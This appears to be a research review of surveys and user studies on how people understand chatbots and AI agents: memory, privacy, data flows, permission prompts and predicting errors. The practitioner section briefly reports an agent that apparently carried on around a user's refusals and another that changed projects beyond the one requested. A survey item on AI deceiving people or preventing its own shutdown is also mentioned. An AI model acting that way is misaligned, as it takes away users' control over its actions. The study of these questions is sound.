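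*How do people think AI works?* suggests that believing AI retrieves answers from a database leads people to trust false answers, but this belief can also lead people to check them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025, asking whether they checked what generative AI told them. One respondent wrote, "No I trust it because it has access to the entire internet". Another did check, because AI was "getting information from Reddit" and other forums where anyone can say anything. Both imagined a system that retrieves information, even though they had read a definition at the start of the questionnaire explaining that generative AI creates new content from patterns in existing data.

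Choosing the correct answer may not help a user much either. Knowing that a chatbot guesses the next word helps a user understand why it can invent a court case, but not predict which requests are likely to fail, whether this product will search first, or whether it will bring up last month's conversation. The word "guessing" could also put someone off using a chatbot for translation, which it may do well. Kieras and Bovair considered an explanation useful if people could infer from it what to do, and by that standard the survey tested a fact of limited value. A survey would reveal more by asking whether a chatbot will give the same answer word for word if asked the same question twice, or whether a court case it cites must exist. People could answer these questions correctly without any theory of how chatbots work.

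### Knowing the word and knowing the problem

Searchlight also asked what it means for AI to "hallucinate". In response, 51% knew that it means making things up, 21% thought that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought that too many questions had overwhelmed it. Non-users did slightly better than users (52% to 49%), though a gap that small could be chance. *How do people think AI works?* concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up.

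People can know about a problem without knowing its name. When Kelley and colleagues described the mistake in plain words, as making up things that don't exist, a majority said that generative AI does this at least sometimes. The plain wording probably overstates public awareness a little, since respondents who had never thought about invented facts could agree that they sound likely. Even so, it is closer to what a user needs to know than the jargon is. A question that YouGov asked in April 2026, about what "LLM" stands for (large language model), also tested knowledge of jargon. Only 34% of Americans and 41% of daily AI users knew. The figure was 60% for Generation Z and 18% for baby boomers, a gap that may reflect who reads technology news more than who can use a chatbot safely.

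In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% said never. In the other survey, 45% chose the database. If both surveys represent the same public, at least 15% of adults must both believe in the database and expect mistakes at least sometimes.

After allowing for people's attitudes and familiarity, the researchers found no clear link between using AI and how often people expected mistakes. People who called themselves very familiar with AI had 2.64 times the odds of saying that mistakes happen often or very often, compared with those who were unfamiliar with it. Those who found it very or extremely useful had about a quarter of the odds of those who found it useless. The survey can't show which group is right, because "often" has no agreed meaning and the error rate depends on the product and the task. It shows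 that people know AI is unreliable in general, but users need to know which answers to check. Of the respondents who gave a relevant answer about checking, 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit will miss errors that look plausible.

### What people take "AI" to mean

A question about "AI" is harder to interpret if respondents have different things in mind. In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues asked 5,119 US adults which technology came to mind first when they thought of AI (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29% (chart in Pew Research Center, 2026). Robots and science fiction (including *The Terminator*) were mentioned by 8%, images and videos by 7%, generative AI or language models by 6%, and search engines by 3%.

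Even the most common association came first for fewer than a third of adults, although 87% in the same survey had heard at least a little about chatbots and 44% had heard a lot, up from 28% in August 2024. A person who thinks of a robot when asked whether "AI" remembers things or can act without permission may give an answer that is wrong about ChatGPT but reasonable for the robot they have in mind.

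The same difficulty affects questions about use. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 36% of adults said they interact with AI at least several times a day. Their answers depend on whether they count recommendations, spam filters and search summaries, and people can't count AI they don't notice. The survey also asked how confident people were in their ability to use chatbots. Of all adults, 18% were extremely or very confident, 22% were somewhat confident, 8% had little or no confidence and 51% didn't use chatbots. More than a third of chatbot users were therefore extremely or very confident. Pew didn't test their ability, so the survey doesn't show whether their confidence was justified.

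### Confidence and test scores

The National AI Opinion Monitor, a series of surveys led by researchers at Rutgers University, compares people's confidence in their understanding of AI with their knowledge of it. In its latest wave, the researchers questioned 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of respondents said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. When respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 48% right on average. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics.

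Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the report, concludes that use seems to increase confidence much faster than knowledge. The figures fit that explanation, but they compare different people at one time, so it is also possible that confident people take up AI sooner. Daily users may also have learned a good deal that the statements didn't cover, such as when their own assistant asks for approval. Still, daily use and a claim to understand the basics are both unreliable signs of knowledge about AI.

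The first wave, from October and November 2024, shows why 48% needs care when compared with tossing a coin. According to Rutgers RAD Collaboratory's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S*, nearly 4,800 respondents classified each of eight statements, three true and five false, as accurate, inaccurate or "not sure". The table compares the results with those expected if people tossed a coin for every statement and never said "not sure".

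| Correct answers out of 8 | Rutgers' label | Respondents | Coin tossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Low knowledge | 27% | 14% |
| 3–4 | Medium knowledge | 51% | 49% |
| 5–8 | High knowledge | 23% | 36% |

The public scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. One likely reason is that "not sure" answers earn no credit, while guesses are right half the time. Someone who answers four statements correctly and says "not sure" to the other four scores 50%, the same as a typical guesser, but holds no false beliefs. Two groups with the same average score, such as daily users and everyone else, could therefore differ a lot in how often they are confidently wrong.

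The mix of statements also affects the scores. A respondent who called every statement inaccurate would have got five right and been placed in the high-knowledge group, while one who called every statement accurate would have got three and been placed in the middle group. Some people in the top group may therefore just be sceptical about AI. Differences between social groups could also reflect knowledge, scepticism or readiness to answer. High scores were more common among people with graduate degrees (29%) than among those without a college degree (20%), and among people with incomes above $100,000 (27%) than among those with incomes below $25,000 (19%). The two waves cannot show whether knowledge has grown, because one test had eight statements and the other had 12.

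The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey with a longer test. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, the polling firm asked 2,000 US adults whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, would gain it within some number of years or would never have it. Of the respondents, 24% got 12 or more right, 61% got between eight and 11, and 15% got seven or fewer.

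Many people knew that AI can recommend films and translate, and that it can't feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive humans, and even fewer correctly judged its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown. Both are failure modes that matter to anyone supervising an agent. But the items were about AI in general, and respondents who got them wrong may reasonably have been thinking of the chatbot on their phone. The correct answer to the item about running a company could also change as AI improves.

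The survey also asked people to rate their own knowledge. High scorers were only somewhat more likely than low scorers to claim a basic understanding (45% against 35%) or a working knowledge (35% against 24%). Respondents also said whether they thought two kinds of future AI would be developed or whether something would prevent it. "Expert-level" AI would match skilled humans across many tasks, and "superhuman" AI would far exceed them.

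| Group | Expects expert-level AI to be prevented | Expects superhuman AI to be prevented |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 8% | 15% |
| Moderate score | 16% | 24% |
| Low score | 26% | 31% |
| Claims no knowledge | 13% | 20% |
| Claims basic understanding | 12% | 17% |
| Claims working knowledge | 15% | 24% |
| Claims advanced or expert knowledge | 25% | 36% |

People who claimed the most knowledge answered much like those who scored lowest. Both groups were also relatively open to unrestricted development of AI, which 46% of self-described advanced users or experts and 39% of low scorers supported. These similar opinions don't prove that the self-described experts know as little as the low scorers. Support for unrestricted development was highest, at 52%, among people who work in AI and machine learning, many of whom presumably know what AI can do.

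Age could explain part of the resemblance. Low scorers were often young, and younger people were also more likely to claim working or advanced knowledge. Adults under 55 were about twice as likely as older adults to expect something to prevent expert-level AI (20% versus 9%). Settling the question would require comparing the test scores of self-described experts with those of other people their age.

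Bryson Gillette found that high, moderate and low scorers used AI about as much as adults overall, except that low scorers were more likely never to have tried it. Searchlight and Rutgers, each using a different test, also found at most a weak link between using AI and knowing about it, and the agreement of all three is stronger evidence than any one result. People who build software are confident too. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 73% of the software practitioners surveyed said they fully understood how their agents behave. Surveys that only ask people to rate their own understanding are therefore a poor guide to what a population knows. *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026) relies on such a rating when it asks how well people understand what generative AI tools do.

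### What happens to the chats

In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week. The survey ran in June and July 2024, so the results are already old. Just over half (53.8%) did not know that companies could use their data to improve a model, 35.8% knew, and 10.5% believed that companies did not use it. Most (76.5%) were unsure whether they could opt out, and only 14.1% knew that they could.

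Roughly one user in ten therefore held a false belief and might have shared a secret because of it. The larger group lacked information that a notice at the right moment could provide. The true figures for the UK may be worse, because Grosse and Ebert recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), which also used Prolific, warns that its participants were probably more familiar with generative AI than the general public.

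The correct answer to a survey question about opting out of training depends on the company. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared developers' privacy policies and found that OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed that they might train on users' data and offered ways to opt out. Google and Meta said they could use chats for training but gave no clear way to opt out. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would switch to an opt-out system. Amazon, Google and OpenAI said they might train on uploaded files, while Microsoft said it did not.

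DuckDuckGo's *Survey* covers more of what happens to a chat after the user closes it. The company questioned 1,944 US adults in June 2026 and found that 53% did not know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only 25% knew that courts and law enforcement can subpoena chats. That was one of six facts shown to respondents, and the others included that employees of the AI company can review chats and that employers can access work accounts. Overall, 43% of respondents knew none of the six, as did a third of those who described themselves as active AI users.

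DuckDuckGo sells a private alternative to these chatbots, so it has an interest in finding that people are badly informed, but its method may have overstated what they know. All six statements were true and respondents only had to say whether they knew them, so anyone who wanted to appear well informed could claim to know them all. Without false statements, there is no way to calculate a false alarm rate and separate knowledge from boasting. The 6% who told Searchlight that a human writes each answer are wrong, but their belief would lead them to assume that a stranger might read what they type, which is a sound precaution given the facts on DuckDuckGo's list.

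Many people seem to be cautious about privacy without knowing the details. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, who tended to disagree that their conversations with chatbots would remain private. A person can doubt that chats are private and still fail every question about training, subpoenas and opting out. But general suspicion doesn't always keep people from confiding in a chatbot. DuckDuckGo found that 32% of AI users had told one something they had kept from people such as a close friend, a parent or a doctor.

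### What assistants can open and do

There is much less survey evidence on what people think chatbots can access. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises an earlier survey about chatbots in group chats on Discord, Telegram, WhatsApp and Slack. Many participants underestimated the bots' access, especially to deleted messages and metadata (such as who sent a message and when). Awareness varied widely between platforms, and people who knew about the access usually kept using the bots because they were useful.

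Grosse and Ebert asked weekly users which other programs their chatbots could access. Of those who used chatbots at work, 8% named their calendar and 6.3% their email, compared with 6.7% and 5.8% of those who used them in their leisure time. Grosse and Ebert treat the answers as reports of what users had done, but the answers are also beliefs about access, and they were not checked against anyone's settings. A user who had forgotten about a connection would have said there was none. Nadia would have correctly reported that her assistant was connected to her email, but the survey would not have revealed her belief that it read only the messages she showed it.

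No national survey appears to test what people believe an agent can open, what it will remember or when it will ask for approval. Surveys that mention "agents" can use the word much more broadly. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) told respondents that agents might include chatbots and physical robots, and asked to what extent current agents had various social abilities. For a set of imaginary scenarios, it also told respondents to assume that the agent could store and process data from interactions. That is reasonable in a study of social intelligence, but a test of mental models would need to ask respondents what they believe about an agent's memory instead of telling them.

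Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* comes closer to the right kind of question because it asks about "your main AI assistant". In September 2025, 37% of 353 US adults said theirs probably or definitely had intentions, 47% said it probably or definitely did not, and 16% weren't sure. With a sample this small, the ten-point gap could be due to chance, and answers about intentions can't be marked right or wrong. But pollsters could use the same wording to ask about behavior that can be checked. They could ask respondents to name their main assistant and say whether they had changed its settings, then ask whether it would open a file or send an email without approval, and compare the answers with that product's defaults.

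## Interviews and usability studies of memory, access and delegation

Smaller studies come closer than national surveys to testing what people expect an agent to open, remember or do without asking. Researchers have interviewed users about memory, asked them to draw where their data goes and watched them hand tasks to an agent for the first time. Most of these studies have 13 to 31 participants, too few to estimate how common a belief is. But researchers can use them to link a belief to behavior it leads to, such as opening a new chat, withholding a card number or writing twice as many instructions.

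### When a new chat isn't a fresh start

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* reports interviews with 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, many of them students. The interviews focused on ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries saved information into later chats. The paper sorts the participants' ideas into four mental models. The table's last column, which isn't part of the study, compares each idea with how the feature works.

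| Mental model | What a participant said | Comparison with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| A buffer for one conversation | Memory lasts only within "the same dialogue window". | True of the context, false of saved memories |
| Part of the training data | The company may relabel past chats and put them into the model. | False of this feature, though a company may also train on chats |
| Active processing | The model picks out points to remember and stores them separately. | Close to correct |
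| No clear idea | "I don't know how it works." | Nothing to mark |

Participants who described active processing often had some technical background, but such a background was no guarantee. One participant who did AI research had never used the memory function.

Some people who think of memory as a buffer open a new chat when the assistant keeps following a bad instruction. This often works, for roughly the reason they think. An instruction from the first message stays in the context and can keep influencing the answers long after the user has changed their mind, but a new chat doesn't include the old conversation. One participant complained that ChatGPT kept modifying code to fit the first requirement, and got around this by starting "a completely new environment".

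Opening a new chat doesn't clear an instruction that the product has saved. Suppose that Nadia, during a busy week, tells her assistant to book only morning meetings, and the product saves the note "prefers morning meetings". A week later she opens a new chat to get rid of the restriction, but the product adds the saved note to the context and the assistant offers her mornings again. She would have to delete the note or turn memory off. A chat in ChatGPT's mode without personalisation, which the paper calls "Incognito mode", would be much closer to the fresh start she wanted.

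Something like this seems to have happened to a participant who studied combustion and found that old questions on the subject kept turning up in unrelated coursework. Another participant had switched memory on and never opened the page for managing it. A user in that position could open new chats for months, find that most of them worked as a fresh start, and become increasingly sure that nothing carries over. The first time something did carry over, the user would think the assistant was being stubborn.

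Saved memories can also affect advertising. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) describes a provider that personalises ads by default and, if memory is on, uses past chats and stored memories to select them. Starting a new chat wouldn't reset the ads either. According to the memory study, people who expect a conversation to vanish are more likely to confide in the assistant. This is plausible, but it is inferred from people's beliefs, and the study did not measure what they disclosed.

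Believing that memory is part of the training data makes people more cautious. One participant who believed this worried that the company was using the data for training from the beginning. People who explain memory this way are confusing saved notes with model weights, but the worry is reasonable wherever a company trains on its users' chats.

It is harder to say how many of the 18 were wrong. They had used a range of products, including Kimi, Doubao and older versions of ChatGPT, and an assistant without saved memory does forget everything outside the current conversation. The paper acknowledges that participants mixed up different kinds of memory, and that some of what they described was not the feature under study. Without a record of each person's product and settings, we can't assume that everyone who said "it only remembers this chat" was wrong.

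### Where a hotel booking goes

An assistant that books a hotel has to share information with others, and users have to guess with whom. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people in the United States to book a room in New York using both Google's Gemini, which searched through Google Hotels, and ChatGPT, which searched through Expedia, a travel company. Participants used scripted prompts and a fake identity, and stopped just before submitting the booking. Then, while thinking aloud, they drew the route their information had taken.

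| Mental model | Route of the information | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | User, chatbot, parent company | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | User, chatbot, parent company, booking service | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | User, then chatbot and parent company as one, sometimes a booking service | 4 | 0 |
| Agent | User, chatbot, booking service | 9 | 21 |

"Agent" here is the study's name for a chatbot that deals directly with the booking service.

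How people saw Google's role affected whether they trusted Gemini. Those who saw the chatbot as a key player did not extend their trust in Google to it. One thought Google had stricter rules for personal data than Gemini did. Those who saw it as a medium or a representation judged it by Google's reputation, which could raise or lower their trust. Of two participants who regarded Gemini and Google as the same thing, one said she probably wouldn't be very concerned about giving Gemini her payment details, because she knew the company, while the other refused to give them because of Google's record on privacy. Knowing where someone thinks their data goes therefore isn't enough to predict what they will share.

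Of the 21 participants, 20 had privacy concerns about Gemini and five about ChatGPT. This surprised Wang and colleagues, because earlier studies had found that people worry less when one company provides the whole service. They suggest that participants found ChatGPT's arrangement easier to understand. Participants noticed the Expedia logo and knew what Expedia does, whereas most overlooked the Google Hotels logo or took it for another part of Google.

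However, the individual results give reason to doubt that the mental models explain the difference. Nine participants drew the same "agent" route for both chatbots, yet eight of them had concerns about Gemini and only three had concerns about ChatGPT. Something else must have mattered to them, perhaps Google's reputation or the difference between the tasks. Gemini appeared to complete the booking itself, while ChatGPT sent the user to Expedia for the last step. Six participants said that ChatGPT didn't need a privacy notice because it had not asked them for sensitive information.

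Wang and colleagues consider all four models incomplete or inaccurate. The model that all 21 participants applied to ChatGPT leaves out OpenAI, the company that runs it. They are unlikely to have all simply forgotten to include the company, because the researchers checked what they said aloud as well as what they drew. Someone who doesn't think of OpenAI as receiving the conversation has little reason to look for its settings on training. The logo that made the booking easier to follow may also have made OpenAI's role harder to notice.

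The products have changed a lot since. Gemini was still called Bard during most of the interviews, and ChatGPT's Expedia plugin was part of a system that OpenAI has since replaced. The counts are therefore weak evidence about today's users. The influence of a familiar logo is more likely to have lasted, because people still have to work out from the screen who is involved.

### Handing over a task

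In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) reviewed the marketing of 102 products sold as AI agents and found that they were advertised for three broad uses: operating other software for the user, creating things such as slides and websites, and research and advice. They then watched 31 people try two popular agents, OpenAI's Operator (now part of ChatGPT Agent) and Manus. Each person had two 20-minute sessions, in which they planned a holiday, made slides for a talk or decided how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before.

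Participants generally completed the easy tasks that Shome and colleagues had chosen, but the researchers still identified five barriers. Agents behaved in ways that didn't match users' mental models, presumed trust they hadn't earned, didn't adapt to different ways of working together, produced too much to read, and judged their own progress badly.

The mismatch with mental models began with the first prompt. Participants didn't know what a prompt would set off, and hesitated because they feared that the agent would produce far more than they needed. Shome and colleagues call this "prompt gambling". Because of this uncertainty, some participants typed only the first step, thinking they had to give the agent one step at a time, and the agent treated it as the whole task. Others wrote a long, detailed prompt to keep the agent on course. One participant expected too little of the agent, thinking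 it would need source material for the slides, and was pleased to find that it did the research itself.

Experienced users also write long instructions, but for a different reason. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 Google employees who regularly used long-running AI tools to describe a project of several months twice, once for a new human colleague and once for an AI. They had 20 minutes for each version, and the order varied. The versions written for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175.

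The additions show what participants thought the AI would get wrong. They saw it as a "literal executor" that follows the wording of an instruction and misses the point. One thought that an AI told to "use a database" might set up something powerful but very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would choose something simple. Participants also expected the AI to "steamroll" ahead when it should stop and ask, so nine of the 16 added rules for checking in, such as a daily report or a requirement to wait for approval before searching the literature. One participant wrote so many rules that they then had to tell the AI it was otherwise free to explore. Nobody gave a human colleague that kind of permission, because they assumed a colleague already had it.

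Someone who saw only a log of the prompts could easily mistake these users for novices, because both groups may write long prompts. A novice may do so because they don't know what the agent will do, while an expert does so because they expect particular problems.

The check-in rules may also give a false sense of security. A permission prompt can block an action until the user answers, but an instruction such as "wait for user approval" is only text in the context, and the AI stops only if it follows it. Participants also believed that an AI can take in almost unlimited material, so some gave it everything they had. This can fill the context, and if the product then drops the instruction to stop and ask, the AI can no longer follow it.

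Petridis and colleagues recorded what people who knew the tools well expected when Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 were in use. They never ran the specifications, so the study doesn't show whether those expectations were right or whether the extra 171 words would have helped. Some of the expectations are probably out of date.

Once an agent is running, its user has to recognise when it needs help. Operator could prompt a user to "Take Over", which meant signing in to a website and then handing control back. Some participants making slides misjudged how much Operator could do on its own, and took this routine request to mean that they were being told to make the slides themselves. One complained that it was like giving someone a job and having them throw it back.

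Failures were even harder to recognise. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. Operator usually froze without an error message, and many users didn't realise anything had gone wrong. Those who did notice blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. One later said they hadn't realised it was failing and put this down to their own ignorance of the platform. These participants can't have been ready to step in, even though they were watching the screen and describing what they saw. Users who leave an agent running in the background would be even less ready to intervene.

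The participants still rated the agents highly. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, the averages for each agent and task ranged from 70 to 91. Novelty and the easy tasks may explain some of the high ratings. An agent can also be useful to someone who can't tell when it has stalled.

Confidence was also a problem in an experiment by Brachman and colleagues. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind*, a blog post about the experiment, reports that 24 employees of a large technology company used an agentic chatbot to search for information. When they explained how it worked, 17 talked about search and nine mentioned ideas such as large language models. The 17 were right that the chatbot searched, but many participants judged an answer by simple signs such as its length, without considering whether its sources were credible, and they were highly confident in some incorrect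 answers. Sixteen wanted to know more about how the system worked, but only 11 of them opened the details it provided, so even interested users may not see an explanation that a product offers.

In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Apple researchers Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine agents that operate a computer through its screen, interviewed eight specialists and then ran a study with 20 users. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025) describes the user study. Participants typed requests into a chat window to book a holiday rental or buy things online, and a researcher secretly carried them out. Participants learned only at the end that a person had been acting as the agent. The six tasks included ambiguous requests, errors and high-risk actions.

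This method lets researchers decide exactly when the "agent" will misunderstand or make a mistake, without waiting for a real product to fail. The resulting framework lists what a user needs to understand about an agent: which tasks it can do, which parts of the screen it controls, which outside services and personal data it can reach, and what damage it could cause. The list is useful for writing quiz questions, but the correct answers would have to come from a real product. heise online's *Apple Study* reports that people preferred less powerful but transparent agents to powerful ones they couldn't see into. In the method that Liang and colleagues describe, participants used a single mock agent and didn't have to choose between a weaker one and a stronger one, so the finding is better understood as a stated preference.

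### People who use agents at work

*Let the Agent Do It?* studied people experienced with AI agents. It drew on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026. Fourteen of them used agents every day, and 12 used Claude Code. The study then turned the recurring answers into a survey, which 115 practitioners completed.

Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding of what agents do as partial or non-existent. In the survey, 73.0% claimed full understanding, 24.3% partial understanding and 0.9% none, and the rest were unsure. But 62.6% of respondents had also doubted whether an agent was really doing what it said, so at least 41 of the 115 must have claimed full understanding despite having had such doubts. These answers are compatible, since someone who understands agents well should know that their reports can be false. But someone who can't tell what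 a particular agent is doing doesn't fully understand that agent, even if they know a lot about agents in general.

The interviews and the survey probably differ for several reasons, the most important of which may be what people took "understanding" to cover. Interviewees had half an hour or more to separate what they could see from what they couldn't. They were fairly confident about outputs and changes to files, but much less so about how an agent decides what to do, when it asks for permission and what happens to their data. One said they understood only the output and "observable things". A survey respondent with the same knowledge could have thought of the changes they review every day and ticked "full".

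Survey respondents only had to choose an option, while interviewees had to put their understanding into words, which can expose gaps, as in teach-back. According to the paper, people usually rate their own understanding too highly. That is a good reason to distrust the 73.0%, but it can't by itself explain the difference between the survey and interview results, because the interviewees were rating themselves too.

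The two groups also differed in experience. Of the survey respondents, 19.1% had used AI assistants for more than two years and 20.9% had worked in IT for at least 16 years. Of the 18 interviewees, one had used assistants for more than two years and none had worked in IT for 16 years. The survey recruited partly through Reddit communities about software and AI agents, where enthusiasts are probably common. More experience could bring better understanding or just more confidence, and the survey had no test to distinguish the two.

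Chance could also account for much of the difference. If the 18 interviewees were a random sample and ten of them claimed full understanding, the share among all such practitioners could be anywhere from about 34% to 75%, a range that includes the survey's 73.0%. The researchers say that the two phases are not directly comparable, and that they used the survey to see whether other practitioners recognised the same patterns.

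They also asked how practitioners deal with permission prompts. The table gives the answers of the 107 respondents who continued to this part of the survey. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
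| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Take more care over writing, deleting or extra privileges | 76.6% |
| Take more care over unexpected requests | 63.6% |

In another question, 70.1% said that they paid close attention to permissions. At least 24 of the 107 participants must have said this without also saying that they read the requests carefully. Perhaps they meant that they look out for certain words, such as "delete". That is a sensible way to save time if the dangerous requests contain those words, but it would miss a harmful command that looks ordinary. Careful reading is probably less common than people reported. Usage records show that 93% of Claude Code's prompts end in approval, but not how many of them anyone read.

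One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first, but stopped caring after finding that the requests were all similar. Another had a deadline three hours away and let the agent generate the code without reading anything. Both knew what a permission prompt was for, so explaining prompts to them again would be unlikely to help. They were careless because of repetition and time pressure, so a careless approval is not always a sign of a false belief.

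The answers about access show a more dangerous gap. Of the respondents, 61.7% said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same about email and other personal information. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant a request if it was read-only. But read access is enough to expose a password, and by default Claude Code doesn't ask before it reads a file. Reviewing finished work is also poorly suited to catching this, because a file that an agent has read but not changed won't appear among the changes. In the survey, 73.9% said they reviewed an agent's changes by hand, but only 26.2% said they watched which files it read.

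Practitioners can also be wrong about what their answer to a prompt means. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent that was fixing a bug. The agent then stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee felt it had worked around the refusals. It may have found an acceptable route, but the interviewee couldn't tell. The paper attributes this to the ambiguity of "no", which can mean "don't take this step" or "don't try to achieve this at all". An agent may act on the first meaning when the person intended the second.

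Granting permission was similarly ambiguous. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. The agent stayed within its permissions but overreached, meaning it acted outside what the user asked for. The interviewee had apparently expected both the request and the permissions to limit the agent. That expectation concerns autonomy, and knowing which folders the agent could reach would not have corrected it.

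Several agents working at once are even harder to follow. One interviewee said that you can't really see what an agent's sub-agents are doing or what instructions they have. Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, interviewed 13 people at Microsoft who were developing multi-agent systems. The developers thought of these systems as teams, with agents in roles such as assistant or reviewer, but had to deal with errors that spread from one agent to the next and with agents stuck in unproductive loops. They learned where the team analogy fails by building the systems. An ordinary user who sees only an agent labelled "reviewer" might expect it to catch an assistant's mistakes, and might take longer to learn that errors can still spread.

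### How far a small sample goes

Interviews are a good way to establish that a belief exists. If 10% of users think that closing a chat erases everything, a random sample of 18 has an 85% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% think so, the chance is about 17%. So when several people in a sample this size describe the same belief unprompted, it is unlikely to be extremely rare among people like them.

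These studies' samples are too small to estimate precisely how common a belief is. Four of Wang and colleagues' 21 participants (19%) thought of Gemini as a medium. Even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 40%, and a belief that no participant mentioned could still be held by as many as 13% of the population. None of the samples was random. One consisted of Google employees, another mostly of Chinese students, and a third of people who answered an advertisement for a study of agents.

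Researchers often stop interviewing at saturation, the point where new interviews no longer bring up new ideas. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, few new ideas appeared after the twelfth interview, and none appeared in the last two. More interviews with similar practitioners would probably have added little, but other people who use agents, such as accountants or pensioners, might have raised different ideas.

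Small studies can also show how a belief guides action. Participants in the memory study told an interviewer what they usually do, but people may misremember or tidy up their reasons afterwards. Shome and colleagues watched users respond to a request to take over and heard them say, as they responded, what they thought it meant. This is stronger evidence because the researchers observed the action while users were stating their beliefs. However, the setting was artificial, and participants had 20 minutes to do a task that somebody else had chosen.

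The next step is to turn what people say in interviews into questions for a larger sample. The practitioner survey did this with habits and opinions, but asked people to rate their own understanding instead of testing it. A survey about memory could describe an instruction that the product has saved and ask whether it would still apply in a new chat. Anyone who opens new chats to reset their assistant would already have an answer, and researchers could mark it right or wrong.

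## Experiments on predicting when an assistant will succeed or fail

A single question can test whether a user knows if a saved instruction carries over to a new chat. Testing whether users know when an assistant will get a task right is harder, because the assistant may succeed at one request and fail at another that looks similar. Researchers study these beliefs with prediction tests, in which participants see some of a system's work, forecast how it will do on new items, and receive a score based on how the system actually does. The forecast can be a probability, an estimated score, or a decision to accept or reject an answer. People who review an agent's finished work make a similar forecast when they decide which parts to check.

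### Learning where a system fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people learn a system's error boundary, the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong. Participants played a game in which objects pass along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin recommends whether to label each one defective. They earned 4 cents for accepting Marvin's advice when it was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. They could also press a "compute" button, which gave the correct label but earned nothing. The rule for what made an object defective was random, so participants couldn't judge the objects themselves and could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

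For one participant, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. She first learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to reject those too, but later made a mistake on another small red circle before she realised that colour didn't matter. She made most of her mistakes before round 45.

On average, participants improved with practice. They earned more when Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, such as "red squares", than when the rule had two parts, such as "red squares or small circles". They struggled most when Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others. In that version, only about half of participants made the best choice, and that share hardly changed over time.

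The payments may partly explain that result. Accepting Marvin's advice was worthwhile only if it was more than 80% likely to be right. For objects outside the rule it was 85% likely to be right, so accepting earned one cent on average, and participants lost little by never learning to do it. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove people who weren't trying, which may have made learning look easier than it was. Even so, the experiment supports their main point that people can learn to work with one system more easily than with another that is equally accurate. A language model's errors are unlikely to follow a rule as simple as "small circles".

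Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, tested what players believed about WordBot, an AI that gives one-word hints to a secret word. They watched 11 people play while thinking aloud, and used what they heard to write a survey for 89 online players. WordBot did not remember earlier rounds and rarely changed its hints in response to wrong guesses. Players who won less often were more inclined to believe that it remembered earlier rounds and adapted its hints to their wrong guesses. They were also more inclined to think it often gave antonyms as hints, which it did only 11% of the time.

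A better understanding of WordBot may have helped people win, or losing may have worsened their understanding, because someone who keeps guessing wrong sees more hints and may start to imagine that each one responds to the last guess. People who played ten rounds understood WordBot no better than those who played five. Knowing how WordBot was built could also mislead people. It had access to a database with plenty of information about Paris, but its hints for "Paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant".

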